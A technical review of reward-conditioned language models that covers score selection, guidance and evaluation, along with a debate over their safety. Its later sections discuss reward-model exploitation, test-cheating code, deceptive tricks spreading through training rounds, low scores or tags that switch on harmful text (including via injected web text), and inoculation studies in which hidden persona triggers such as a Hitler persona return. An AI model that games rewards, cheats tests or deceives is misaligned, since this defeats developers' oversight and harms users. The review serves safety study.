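Even if a model has learned perfectly which text goes with which score, a developer must choose the score to request at generation. The highest available score can be a poor choice because very high scores are rare in training and may come from the reward model's mistakes, as with the padded answers. A developer can instead request a fixed score that was common in training, request a high percentile, or draw the score at random with extra weight on high values. Some researchers have even requested scores higher than any training example achieved.

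### Fixed scores and percentiles

The easiest option is to request the same score every time. With standardised scores, for instance, a developer might put a 2 in front of every prompt. But finding a good number takes trial and error. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained a simple network to control simulated robots, with the average future reward as an input. On a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100, the best score to request ranged from 40 to 110, depending on the dataset.

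One of the datasets mixed attempts by a mediocre walking robot with attempts by an expert one. Requesting 100 produced a return of 70, while requesting 110 produced 105. The network could imitate either robot but nothing in between, so the return jumped from one level to the other. Emmons and colleagues call choosing the request without trials in the environment an important open problem. This problem is less serious for text, because a developer can easily generate and rate a few hundred responses at several requested scores.

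The 90th percentile is the score that 90% of the training responses fall below, so it rises when the developer adds better responses. If the model was trained with a reward token for the top tenth of responses, the program can request scores above that percentile by using the token. A model trained on exact scores has never had a range such as "at least 1.3" as an input, so the program has to pick a training score above 1.3 at random and request that.

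Requesting a higher percentile targets responses with a better average score, but the model has fewer training examples of them. Out of 100,000 training examples, the top 10% contains 10,000 and the top 0.1% only 100. Like the labels, the percentile should be relative to responses to the same prompt.

### Drawing the score at random

A program can randomly draw the score to request for each response, making high scores more likely than they were in training. If the scores are weighted correctly, this gives exactly the policy that RLHF aims for.

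Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the base distribution and $P(r \mid x)$ the probability that a response drawn from it scores $r$. The program draws the requested score from

$$q(r \mid x) = \frac{P(r \mid x)\,e^{r}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,e^{r},$$

and then generates a response under that score. A given response $y$ has only one score, $r(x,y)$, so a perfect model writes it only when the draw produces that score. Among the responses with that score, its probability is $p(y \mid x)/P(r(x,y) \mid x)$, because requesting a score leaves the relative probabilities unchanged. Multiplying the two gives

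$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{P(r(x,y) \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}}{Z(x)} \cdot \frac{p(y \mid x)}{P(r(x,y) \mid x)} = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

RLHF with a KL penalty of weight 1 looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the average score minus the KL divergence from the base distribution. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/p)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. Writing $\pi^*$ for the policy just derived, the objective becomes

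$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r\big] - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{p\,e^{r}}{\pi}\right] = \log Z - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the random draw and RLHF have the same ideal result.

Suppose the possible scores are 0, 1 and 2, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$ gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15. Dividing by this total gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and the mean score rises from 0.50 to 1.06. Other rules give different trade-offs:

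| Rule | Share scoring 0 | Share scoring 1 | Share scoring 2 | Mean score | KL divergence | Mean minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Exponential weights | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Always 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

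Always requesting 2 gives the highest mean score but restricts the model to a tenth of its usual responses. Always requesting 1 is worse than the random draw because it gives a lower mean score and moves the model four times as far from the base distribution. This is partly because it excludes the best responses as well as the worst.

For a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the weights become $e^{r/\beta}$. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66 and raises the mean to 1.59. In RLHF, developers have to choose $\beta$ before training, but here they can set it at generation. Its effect depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

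The program needs $P(r \mid x)$ for each prompt, which is difficult to obtain in practice. A model can learn to predict this distribution if the score comes after the prompt and is included in the loss. Yang and colleagues compute the loss only on the response, so their model doesn't learn it. If the program used the overall frequency of each score instead, it would request scores that responses to some prompts can't reach. If the labels are ranks within each prompt, however, the distribution is the same for every prompt and doesn't need to be estimated. With five equally common bands and the band number as the score, a program using exponential weights requests the top band 64% of the time and the next one 23%.

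Versions of this rule have worked in games. Lee, Nachum and colleagues, in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one model in 2022 on recorded play from 41 Atari games, at every level of skill. (They are a different group from Lee, Cho and Park.) At each step, the model predicts a probability for every possible return, and the program draws one using the log-weight

$$\log P(R) + 10\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}.$$

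A return at the top of the range therefore gets about 22,000 times as much extra weight as one at the bottom, but a return to which the model assigns zero probability still gets no weight. The typical score in the training data was 101% of a human player's, and the model reached 126%. Because the program draws a new return at every step, the proof above doesn't apply exactly. The comparison doesn't show whether a well-chosen fixed request would have done as well. The researchers also trained each model only once.

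Chen and colleagues used a similar rule to find shortest paths from random walks. They multiplied the model's predicted probability for a path of $k$ steps by $(11-k)^{10}$, which gives a three-step path 18 times the weight of a five-step path. The developer therefore didn't have to know the length of the shortest path in advance.

### Requests above the training maximum

In their Atari experiments, Chen and colleagues requested a return close to the highest in the dataset for two games and about five times the highest for two others. The table also shows results for the same network trained without returns. On the table's scale, random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100.

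| Game | Requested return | Score with the return | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | About the dataset's maximum | 267.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | About the dataset's maximum | 106.1 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | About five times the maximum | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | About five times the maximum | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The return clearly helped in Breakout and probably helped in Pong, though the results varied a lot across the three training runs. It made little or no difference in the two games with fivefold requests. The games differ in too many ways to attribute this to the size of the request, but the results don't support requesting unattainable returns.

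They also varied the requested return over a wide range and plotted the return achieved. Requested and achieved returns were strongly correlated in every task, and almost matched in Pong and for two of the simulated robots. In Seaquest, requesting returns above the dataset's maximum produced returns above it. The model did extrapolate there, but at a very low level of play. The recorded players were close to random by professional standards, so there was a lot of room for easy improvement.

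In later tests, the result depended on the architecture. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared Decision Transformer with Emmons and colleagues' simpler network on a simulated walking robot. On the dataset with the most poor attempts, the simpler network's performance rose as the requested return increased, up to about the best return in the data, and then dropped steeply. Decision Transformer's performance stayed roughly level regardless of the requested return.

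Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attention lets Decision Transformer ignore a return it can't use, because the return has its own token. To test this, they combined the return and the robot's state in a single token. Performance then fell quickly when the requested return was above the training range, as it had with the simpler network. This supports their explanation, though normalisation may also contribute, since it limits how much a very large number can change a separate return token. If the result carries over to language models, adding the score to every word's embedding is riskier for extreme requests than giving the score its own position.

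If the curve is level, an excessive request neither harms nor improves the result. Nguyen and colleagues designed a training method to produce this behaviour. They take roughly the best 5% of attempts, add a random amount to each return that lifts it above the dataset's maximum, and train the network to take the same actions. They also train more often on high-return attempts. Together, the changes improved the simpler network by 18% and Decision Transformer by 8% on a set of locomotion tasks, without tuning the request. A developer could do the same with text by sometimes raising the scores of the best responses to arbitrary higher values, so that an extreme request produces something like the best training text.

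Yang and colleagues trained a language model on a single reward and found that the achieved score on held-out prompts rose with the requested one. They think the model may be able to extrapolate to higher requests. Hu and colleagues requested a 5, which was also well above most of their training scores, but they show only one answer to that request. Neither result shows at what requested score a language model's achieved score stops rising or starts to fall, or whether text that scores above the training range is actually better.

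### Requesting several scores

Yang and colleagues derive their rule for turning a user's weights into requested scores from an optimisation problem. Let $z_i$ be the achieved score for quality $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ the user's weight for it. They maximise

$$\sum_i w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\sum_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le 1.$$

The constraint represents the conflict between qualities. With $p = 2$ and two qualities, the possible results lie inside a quarter circle, so raising one eventually lowers the other. The solution is $z_i = w_i/\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. As $p$ grows, the quarter circle approaches a square, in which both qualities can reach their maximum at once. The solution then is to request the maximum for every quality, whatever the user's weights. To make the weights matter, Yang and colleagues lower the request for any quality with less than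 an equal share of the weight, which gives the rule described earlier.

These are the requests when both scores run from −4 to 4:

| Weights | Linear rule | Rule for $p = 2$ | Rule for $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 4 and 4 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.4 and −2.4 | 3.8 and −2.1 | 4 and −0.8 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 |

The last two rules gave very similar results in experiments. For both, Yang and colleagues assume that the achieved score rises linearly with the requested score. This assumption can fail badly, as it did with Emmons and colleagues' walking robot.

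The range from −4 to 4 is roughly the one Yang and colleagues use. They standardise the scores and set the limits at the largest and smallest of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution, so that a few outliers in the data don't determine the request. A 4 is still an extreme request. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about 5 of 160,000 responses would score above 4 on one quality, and hardly any would do so on two at once.

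Their main experiment used Llama 2 7B and a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the weights, generated responses to 2,000 test prompts for each setting and averaged the scores. They compared reward conditioning with Rewarded Soups and with reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the rewards, which requires a separate model for each set of weights. Reward conditioning achieved better combinations of scores than both. Its advantage was larger in a second experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, where the rewards were faithfulness to the post and human preference.

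| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, five sets of weights | 1,477 |
| Rewarded Soups | 623 |
| Reward conditioning, fixed collection only | 54 |
| Reward conditioning, one further round | 104 |
| Reward conditioning, two further rounds | 153 |

The reported saving of about 90% applies to a developer who needs five models. Reinforcement learning took about 295 hours per set of weights, so a developer who needs only one set would save about half with the two-round version.

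Often no text can achieve all the requested scores. For a question about committing a crime, there may be no response that both reward models score highly. The Bayes formula is then undefined, because it divides by the probability of a combination of scores that never occurs, so it doesn't determine what the model should write. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed the forged documents the user would need. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it did not understand the question. With equal weights, which request the maximum score for both, it gave ordinary advice about applying for jobs and ignored the fake identity.

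The evasive answer follows the request, because putting all the weight on harmlessness also means requesting the lowest possible helpfulness. A developer who wants a polite refusal that offers some other help should request a moderate helpfulness score instead.

The method failed when two scores were positively correlated. Yang and colleagues tried two reward models trained on similar data, with a correlation of 0.60, and then the length and reading level of summaries, with a correlation of 0.35. In both cases, changing the weights produced no clear trade-off. They suggest that the model followed one score and ignored the other. Few training examples would teach it to separate them. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, only about 1 response in 600 is more than one standard deviation above average on the first score and more than one below on the second, compared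 with 1 in 40 if the scores are unrelated. This hardly matters for two near-identical reward models, but a user might well want a long summary in simple language.

### Guidance

If the model responds too weakly to the score, the program can amplify its response. It computes the next token's probabilities twice, with the score and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log p_w(y_i) = \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + w\Big[\log p(y_i \mid x, r, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

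The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $w = 0$, the score has no effect, and $w = 1$ is ordinary reward conditioning. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the score raises the probability of the first from 0.20 to 0.40 when $w = 1$. That probability becomes 0.64 when $w = 2$ and 0.83 when $w = 3$. Guidance roughly doubles the computation for generation and requires a model that was also trained on examples without a score.

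The method comes from image generation, where MIRO uses a version with a low score in place of no score. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, connect it to reinforcement learning. They train a network that controls robots on actions labelled "good" or "bad", with the label missing 10% of the time. In theory, guidance then draws actions with probabilities proportional to

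$$p(a)\; p(\text{good} \mid a)^{w},$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ without a label. If the chance of a "good" label grows exponentially with the quality of the action, this is the ideal policy for a KL penalty of weight $1/w$.

A developer could get the same behaviour with text by assigning labels at random. In the earlier example, responses scoring 0, 1 and 2 would get the label "good" with probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which are proportional to $e^r$. Requesting "good" would then produce scores of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, as the random draw did. Ideal guidance with $w = 2$ would match a KL penalty of 0.5. The program wouldn't need $P(r \mid x)$ for either method.

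If ordinary labels mark every response above a threshold as "good" and the rest as "bad", then $p(\text{good} \mid a)$ is always 1 or 0, so in theory raising it to a higher power $w$ changes nothing. Frans and colleagues point this out about their own labels, but found that a higher $w$ still improved performance. For text, part of the reason may be that guidance is applied to each token separately. An unfinished response can have any probability from 0 to 1 of ending up "good", so a higher $w$ favours tokens that raise that probability. The resulting distribution over whole responses differs from the ideal one and may be less varied.

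In experiments with simulated robots, performance improved as $w$ rose, up to a point, and then got worse. Frans and colleagues also tried guidance towards a goal, such as a place in a maze, with $w$ fixed at 3. Compared with $w = 1$, the success rate rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% on a cube-moving task. On some of the 24 tasks it stayed the same or fell, for example from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters. They didn't test the method outside simulation. In a language model, guidance would amplify everything the model associates with the score, so if high scores go with long responses, guidance would make the responses even longer.

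### A test for the requested score

A model can produce better text when a user requests a high score without really following the score, and it can follow the score without producing better text. A thorough test has to separate these cases:

1. Take about 500 prompts that weren't in the training data. Generate a response to each at seven or so requested scores, from low to the training maximum and a little above it. Use the same prompts and sampling settings throughout.
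2. Rate every response with the reward model that labelled the training data and with an independent rater. The independent rater should come from a different base model and different preference data, and people should rate a sample.
3. For each rater, calculate the rank correlation between requested and achieved scores within each prompt, the slope of the line that best fits them, and the spread of achieved scores at each request.
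4. Generate responses without a score, and compare the results with a second model that trained on the same text with the scores shuffled.
5. Repeat the sweep on unfamiliar kinds of prompts and on long responses, with separate ratings for the beginning and the end.
6. Run standard benchmarks of general ability on the original model and on the trained one, with a high request and with none.

The three statistics in step 3 detect different faults. If the achieved score rises by only 0.1 for every point requested, the slope shows the problem, but the rank correlation can still be perfect. If half the responses to a request for 2 score 1 and the other half score 3, only the spread shows the problem. The developer should fit the slope only to requests within the training range, because achieved scores may level off above it, which would lower the slope even if the model follows requests within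 the range well.

The comparison without a score matters because a steep rise in quality with the requested score can come entirely from low scores making the output worse. In Luo and colleagues' maths test, accuracy was 51 points higher with fully positive feedback than with fully negative feedback, but only about 5 points higher than the base model's. Most of the 51-point difference therefore came from the model doing worse on request, which has little practical use.

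A model trained with shuffled scores shows what the results look like when the score carries no information. Its slope should be close to zero, so a clear slope suggests an error in the test, such as using different prompts for different requested scores. Comparing this model with the original model also shows how much of any improvement comes just from training on the text.

These invented numbers show what the independent rater adds. Both raters' scores are standardised so that responses without a requested score average 0.

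| Requested score (invented data) | Training rater | Independent rater | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 210 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 205 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 330 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 480 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 690 |

The slope is 0.61 for the training rater and −0.04 for the independent one. Together, the columns suggest that the model has learned to write longer responses, which the training rater scores higher and the independent rater doesn't. A developer who saw only the second column would conclude that the method works. The independent rater could also be too crude to detect real improvements. Human ratings would settle that, and comparing responses of similar length would show whether anything besides length had changed.

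When the model is given several scores, the developer should change one requested score at a time and measure all the achieved scores. If raising the requested helpfulness from 0 to 2 raises achieved helpfulness by 1 and lowers achieved harmlessness by 1, the model is treating the two as opposites. Two correlated scores, like those Yang and colleagues tried, would move together whichever one the developer changed.

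### How the published tests compare

| Study | Requests compared | Check on the training rater | Comparison without the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Wide range of returns | Not needed, because the game supplies the true score | Same network trained without returns |
| Yang and colleagues | Range of scores for one reward, range of weights for several | None reported | Original and fine-tuned models |
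| *Quark* | All five reward tokens | Human raters, for the top token | Original GPT-2 |
| Korbak and colleagues | "Good" only | None for the main scores | Ordinary pretraining |
| Hu and colleagues | One example at three scores | Human graders and GPT-4, at a high score | Starting model |
| Luo and colleagues | Four kinds of written feedback | Correct answers to maths problems | Base model |

None of these studies includes all the checks, and none makes a comparison with shuffled scores. Quark comes closest among those that use reward scores. It compared all its reward tokens, tried an unfamiliar kind of prompt, used human raters and measured the fluency and variety of the text. But the human ratings cover only the top token, so they can't show whether people would notice differences between the five tokens. Toxicity is also easier to recognise than general helpfulness, and the continuations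 were short.

Yang and colleagues have the most direct evidence that a language model follows a requested helpfulness score. However, they used the same small reward models, two of them based on GPT-2 Large, to label the training text and grade the results. The reinforcement-learning baselines were optimised for those reward models too, so the comparison between methods is fair in that respect, but it isn't evidence that either method made the responses better. The responses were at most 128 tokens long, too short to test whether the score's influence fades as a response gets longer.

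Korbak and colleagues tested general ability and hostile prompts most thoroughly, but they used only two labels, so the model had no range of scores to follow. Luo and colleagues have the best check on the rater, because maths answers can be marked right or wrong without it, though their input was words.

The missing test wouldn't take much compute. For each of 500 prompts, a developer would generate one response at each of seven requested scores and one with no requested score. That makes 4,000 responses to generate and rate, compared with the 20,000 that Yang and colleagues generate in each further round of training.

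## The safety case for conditioning on reward, and the objections

Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have argued that reward conditioning is a safer way to get high-scoring behaviour than reinforcement learning. In their analogy, reinforcement learning is like adjusting an image until a classifier is as certain as possible that it shows a cat, which produces a jumble of whiskers and ears. Reward conditioning is like asking an image generator for a cat and getting something similar to the cat pictures in its training data.

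The argument has four premises:

1. A conditioned model stays close to text it has already seen.
2. A high but ordinary request exploits the rater's mistakes less than maximising the score does.
3. Conditioning preserves the variety of the responses.
4. If the model trains in rounds, new behaviour spreads slowly enough for people to notice it.

### Staying close to familiar text

A model that learns from a fixed dataset doesn't act during training, so it can't do damage by experimenting. The data can also reflect constraints that the reward leaves out. If the human demonstrators never knock over a vase, a model that imitates their best attempts probably won't either, even if knocking one over doesn't lower the reward. The same applies to deception if the demonstrators don't deceive anyone, but internet text does contain deception.

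A real model can also behave in new ways when it gets an unfamiliar prompt. Supporters reply that language and image models usually produce normal-looking output even for nonsense prompts, though they consider this weak evidence.

Another objection is that a network may have to do some planning itself to predict text by people who make plans. If a process inside the network had its own goal, it could predict the training text perfectly and still behave differently on other inputs. Reward conditioning can't correct this, because the training loss would be the same either way.

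Supporters answer that an imitator at least won't deliberately do what its demonstrators wouldn't, while a model trained with reinforcement learning can find creative and harmful ways to earn reward. Critics accept this for pure imitation. But many supporters also believe that RLHF makes hidden goals more likely than conditioning does, and that claim lacks a precise argument. Supporters usually point out that some RLHF-trained models say they don't want to be shut down, but this is weak evidence of hidden goals.

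### How a quantilizer limits exploitation

The second premise draws on the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to an agent that maximises its score (announced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the responses people would write, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of it. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the top tenth.

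A perfect reward-conditioned model acts as a quantilizer when a user requests the top tenth. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal by Benjamin Kolb, likewise describes sampling above a score threshold as quantilization. Jeremy Gillen's *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) credits Sam Marks and Charlie Steiner, among others, with noticing that conditioned models behave much like such "soft" optimisers.

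The safety guarantee takes one step to prove. Let $\gamma(y)$ be the trusted probability of response $y$. The quantilizer gives $y$ the probability $\gamma(y)/q$ if it is in the top fraction and 0 otherwise, so its probability $p(y)$ is never more than $\gamma(y)/q$. For any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[c(y)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\gamma}[c(y)].$$

If 1 in 100,000 trusted responses is disastrous, then at most 1 in 10,000 of the top tenth by reward is disastrous. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know what makes a response disastrous.

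But exploitation can grow as the request becomes more extreme. In the earlier example of padded answers, requesting the top 30% raised their share from 5% to 17%, which is $5\%/0.3$, and requesting the top 5% raised it to 100%. These increases are the largest the guarantee allows, because the rater's mistakes were all among the highest-scored answers.

Gillen therefore proposes choosing $q$ according to how reliable the score is. A simple version, close to one that Taylor had already worked out, shows the idea. Suppose scores and true quality both run from 0 to 1, and the score is wrong by 0.02 on average on ordinary text. In the top fraction $q$, the average error is then at most $0.02/q$. If the scores are evenly spread, the average score there is $1 - q/2$, so the average true quality is at least

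$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{0.02}{q}.$$

| Fraction requested | Average score | Guaranteed average quality |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Top half | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Top fifth | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Top twentieth | 0.975 | 0.575 |
| Top fiftieth | 0.99 | None |

Conditioning on the top fifth of text by reward-model score gives the best guarantee. Conditioning on a smaller fraction raises the score but makes the worst case worse. To use this rule, a developer needs people to judge a sample of ordinary text, because the reward model's error has to be estimated independently of the reward model.

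Commenters on Gillen's post objected that some exploitation remains and that it will always be tempting to optimise a little harder until it is too late. Gillen agreed with both points but hoped that developers would be less inclined to change a calculated $q$ than one they had picked by hand.

The factor $1/q$ can compound over long tasks. If a program requests the top tenth separately for each of ten replies, the factor can grow from 10 to $10^{10}$ over the whole conversation. Gillen's solution is to define the top fraction over complete plans and then choose each action given the earlier ones. For reward conditioning, this means giving the whole conversation one score, which brings back the problem of luck in users' replies and tool results.

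These arguments don't clearly favour conditioning over RLHF, since drawing the requested score with exponential weights gives the same ideal policy as RLHF with a KL penalty. Suppose one response in a million exploits a bug in the reward model and scores 20, while all the others score about 0. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the ideal RLHF policy gives the exploit $e^{20}$ times its original weight, so it makes up 99.8% of responses. If the user instead conditions on a score in the top tenth, the exploit makes up at most 1 in 100,000 responses. But a user who requests a score of exactly 20 gets the exploit every time, so the protection comes from requesting a moderate score rather than from supplying the score as input.

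### Variety and capability

An ideal conditioned model keeps the relative probabilities of all responses in the requested range, so a user who wants several different drafts can still get them. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would, if fully optimized, produce only the highest-scoring response.

Critics point to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated samples. It showed mode collapse, a tendency to give nearly the same answer every time, which people had blamed on RLHF. However, that model was trained by filtering for high ratings rather than conditioning on them, and in Quark's experiments, training on only the top quantile reduced variety much more than training on all five quantiles did. The Online Decision Transformer is a better counterexample, because after online fine-tuning it performed nearly the same whatever return the user requested. The premise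 therefore looks more plausible for models that keep training on text of every quality.

Conditioning may also reduce capability, because predicting text at every score is harder than writing only good text. In Luo and colleagues' maths experiments, the conditioned model matched GRPO only after training in rounds, and those rounds also change which text is familiar to the model.

### How fast new behaviour spreads

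Suppose a model training in rounds writes a deceptive answer that gets a very high score. Supporters expect such answers to stay rare for a while, because one example barely changes the training data. That would give people time to find them and lower their scores before they become common. Supporters also suggest keeping a fixed share of human-written text in the data, for instance half.

The Bayes formula shows how much time this would give. Suppose 1 in 10,000 human-written responses uses a trick that always puts it in the top fifth. A perfect model asked for the top fifth uses the trick five times as often as its training data does. Each later round trains on the newest responses, with or without human text mixed in:

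| Round | No human text | Half human text | Nine tenths human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 31% | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 100% | 6.5% | 0.09% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 0.09% |

Keeping half the data human-written delays the takeover by three rounds but doesn't prevent it. When the model is asked for outputs with rewards in the top fifth, more than 80% of the data must be human-written to stop the growth. A share that high holds back useful new behaviour just as much.

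Without human text, someone who reads 200 responses in round 3 would find two or three with the trick, and by round 5 almost a third of responses would contain it. Whether people would catch it before it spreads depends on how many responses they read in each round and whether they recognise the trick, which can be hard because deceptive text can look very similar to honest text. A real model might also learn a trick faster than in this calculation if it generalises from a few examples.

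### The low score as a switch for bad text

Reward conditioning teaches the model to write bad text on request. How dangerous this is depends on what the score measures. Requesting very low helpfulness may just produce an irrelevant answer, but requesting very low harmlessness means requesting harmful text.

Roger Dearnaley's *How to Control an LLM's Behavior* (2023) presents this ability as an advantage. Building on Korbak and colleagues' work, Dearnaley proposes marking pretraining text with separate tags for traits such as deceit, power-seeking, criminality and anger. The program can then block any of these tags during generation. A company could use the same model for customer service and fiction writing, forbidding angry text only in customer service.

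The tags could also act as an alarm. Before the program blocks the deceit tag, it can record the probability the model assigned to it. A sudden rise in that probability might mean that a user's prompt is pushing the model towards deceit. Maini and colleagues' SafeBeam later used a similar signal to choose between continuations.

Dearnaley argues that labelling text is easier than policing a capable model, because the classifier only has to catch deceit by past writers, who can't adapt to the classifier. One commenter objected that a model barred from bad text couldn't warn anyone about a danger. Dearnaley replied that the tags should mark only sentences that deceive, so the classifier has to distinguish them from sentences about deceit.

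Misuse is harder to rule out. Commenters worried that someone with leaked weights, or a software bug, could turn on the bad behaviour. Dearnaley agreed that releasing the weights of a model with a criminality tag would be unwise. He suggested training a second model to copy the first with that tag permanently off, which would make the copy worse at writing crime fiction. He also expects skilled attackers to get around the tags. He proposes the method for AI of roughly human ability, not for anything much smarter.

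The form of the score affects who can set it. If the score is written in ordinary digits, a user can type "Score: −3", and so can the author of a web page that the model reads. If it is a reserved token, a program can remove that token from users' text, and if it is a vector, users can't type it at all. But anyone who has the model's weights can set the score in any of these forms. People can already get bad text from ordinary models with clever prompts or fine-tuning, so a low score mainly makes this easier and more reliable.

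Leaving the score out of a prompt is also risky, because the model then samples from the base distribution, which includes bad text in its usual proportion. A developer could reduce this risk by leaving scores off only good training examples, so that a prompt without a score also leads to good text.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, a method from 2025, is similar. The developer puts an instruction asking for the bad behaviour in front of the training examples that show it, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Experiments with this method test whether a trait learned with the instruction stays absent without it.

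Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then gave Spanish answers to about 60% of new prompts. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish answers in the training data, the model reliably answered new prompts in French.

They also trained models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost removed this effect. The model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed after training, perhaps because the instruction described the malice and not the code.

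In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that cheat by passing only the test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for such cheating, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without the request. But the wording mattered a lot. In a test on flattery, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond".

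The instruction also has to mean something to the model. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string didn't prevent emergent misalignment, which is a concern for new reward tokens. But after they taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a plain instruction. Teaching it to associate "Alice" with capital letters worked less well. Reward tokens may acquire meaning more reliably, because the training data shows good text after one token and bad text after another.

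Later work found that the suppressed trait can return. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that gives it a hidden Hitler persona, triggered by a particular answer format. With that format, a model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and set aside one where it failed. The other nine rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when the training instruction was restored.

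Similar instructions also triggered the persona, including some with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Reward conditioning could have the same problem, because "Score: 1.4" and "Score: −0.8" look very similar. If the model learns to associate the format itself with bad text, a request for a high score might sometimes produce bad text. Training on good text after high scores should counteract this, whereas an inoculated model never sees the opposite instruction during training. No published experiment seems to test this with reward scores.

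Reward conditioning in rounds trains a model on its own responses, which may reduce the misalignment that spreads beyond the training task. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested it on other questions with the training instruction restored. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. Related instructions no longer triggered misalignment when GPT-4.1 had written the answers. Training on a model's own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

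*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B and found 3 misaligned responses out of 721 under harmless cues. Dubiński and colleagues also reported a low rate for this model and dataset. But the repeat used only one training run, and leakage varied a lot between runs in the Hitler experiment.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) comes closest to testing a reward token. It taught a model a special token for quarantined behaviour, then used that token in the instructions while fine-tuning the model on risky advice. Afterwards, phrases such as "quarantine mode" increased misalignment even without the token, though they had no effect before the fine-tuning. Even if a "bad" reward token is blocked, ordinary words that the model has come to associate with it might therefore still trigger misaligned behaviour.

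Researchers have tried two remedies. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter, an added component that the developer removes after training. The trained behaviour leaked to related prompts much less than it did with inoculation prompting. A reward-conditioned model could also keep its low-score behaviour in a removable component, although nobody seems to have tried this. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies further training that teaches an inoculated model to give its normal answer even when the prompt includes the instruction. Applied to low scores, such training would stop them from triggering low-score behaviour, but it would also remove the ability to request different scores.

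### Which proposed experiments have been run

Supporters proposed several experiments in 2022 to test the safety case. Each would compare a model trained in rounds, preferably with percentile requests, with ordinary reinforcement learning and with the same starting model fine-tuned with a KL penalty. No published study seems to have run these tests as proposed.

| Proposed experiment | Closest result so far |
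|---|---|
| Train on safe human demonstrations in simple grid worlds, then see which unsafe shortcuts appear during practice and how suddenly | None found |
| Optimise against a frozen reward model for summaries and see how quickly people start to dislike the results | Luo and colleagues compared rater scores with correct maths answers, using written feedback |
| See whether the model discovers a bug in the game Qbert that gives unlimited points | Chen and colleagues trained on recorded Qbert play, without practice |
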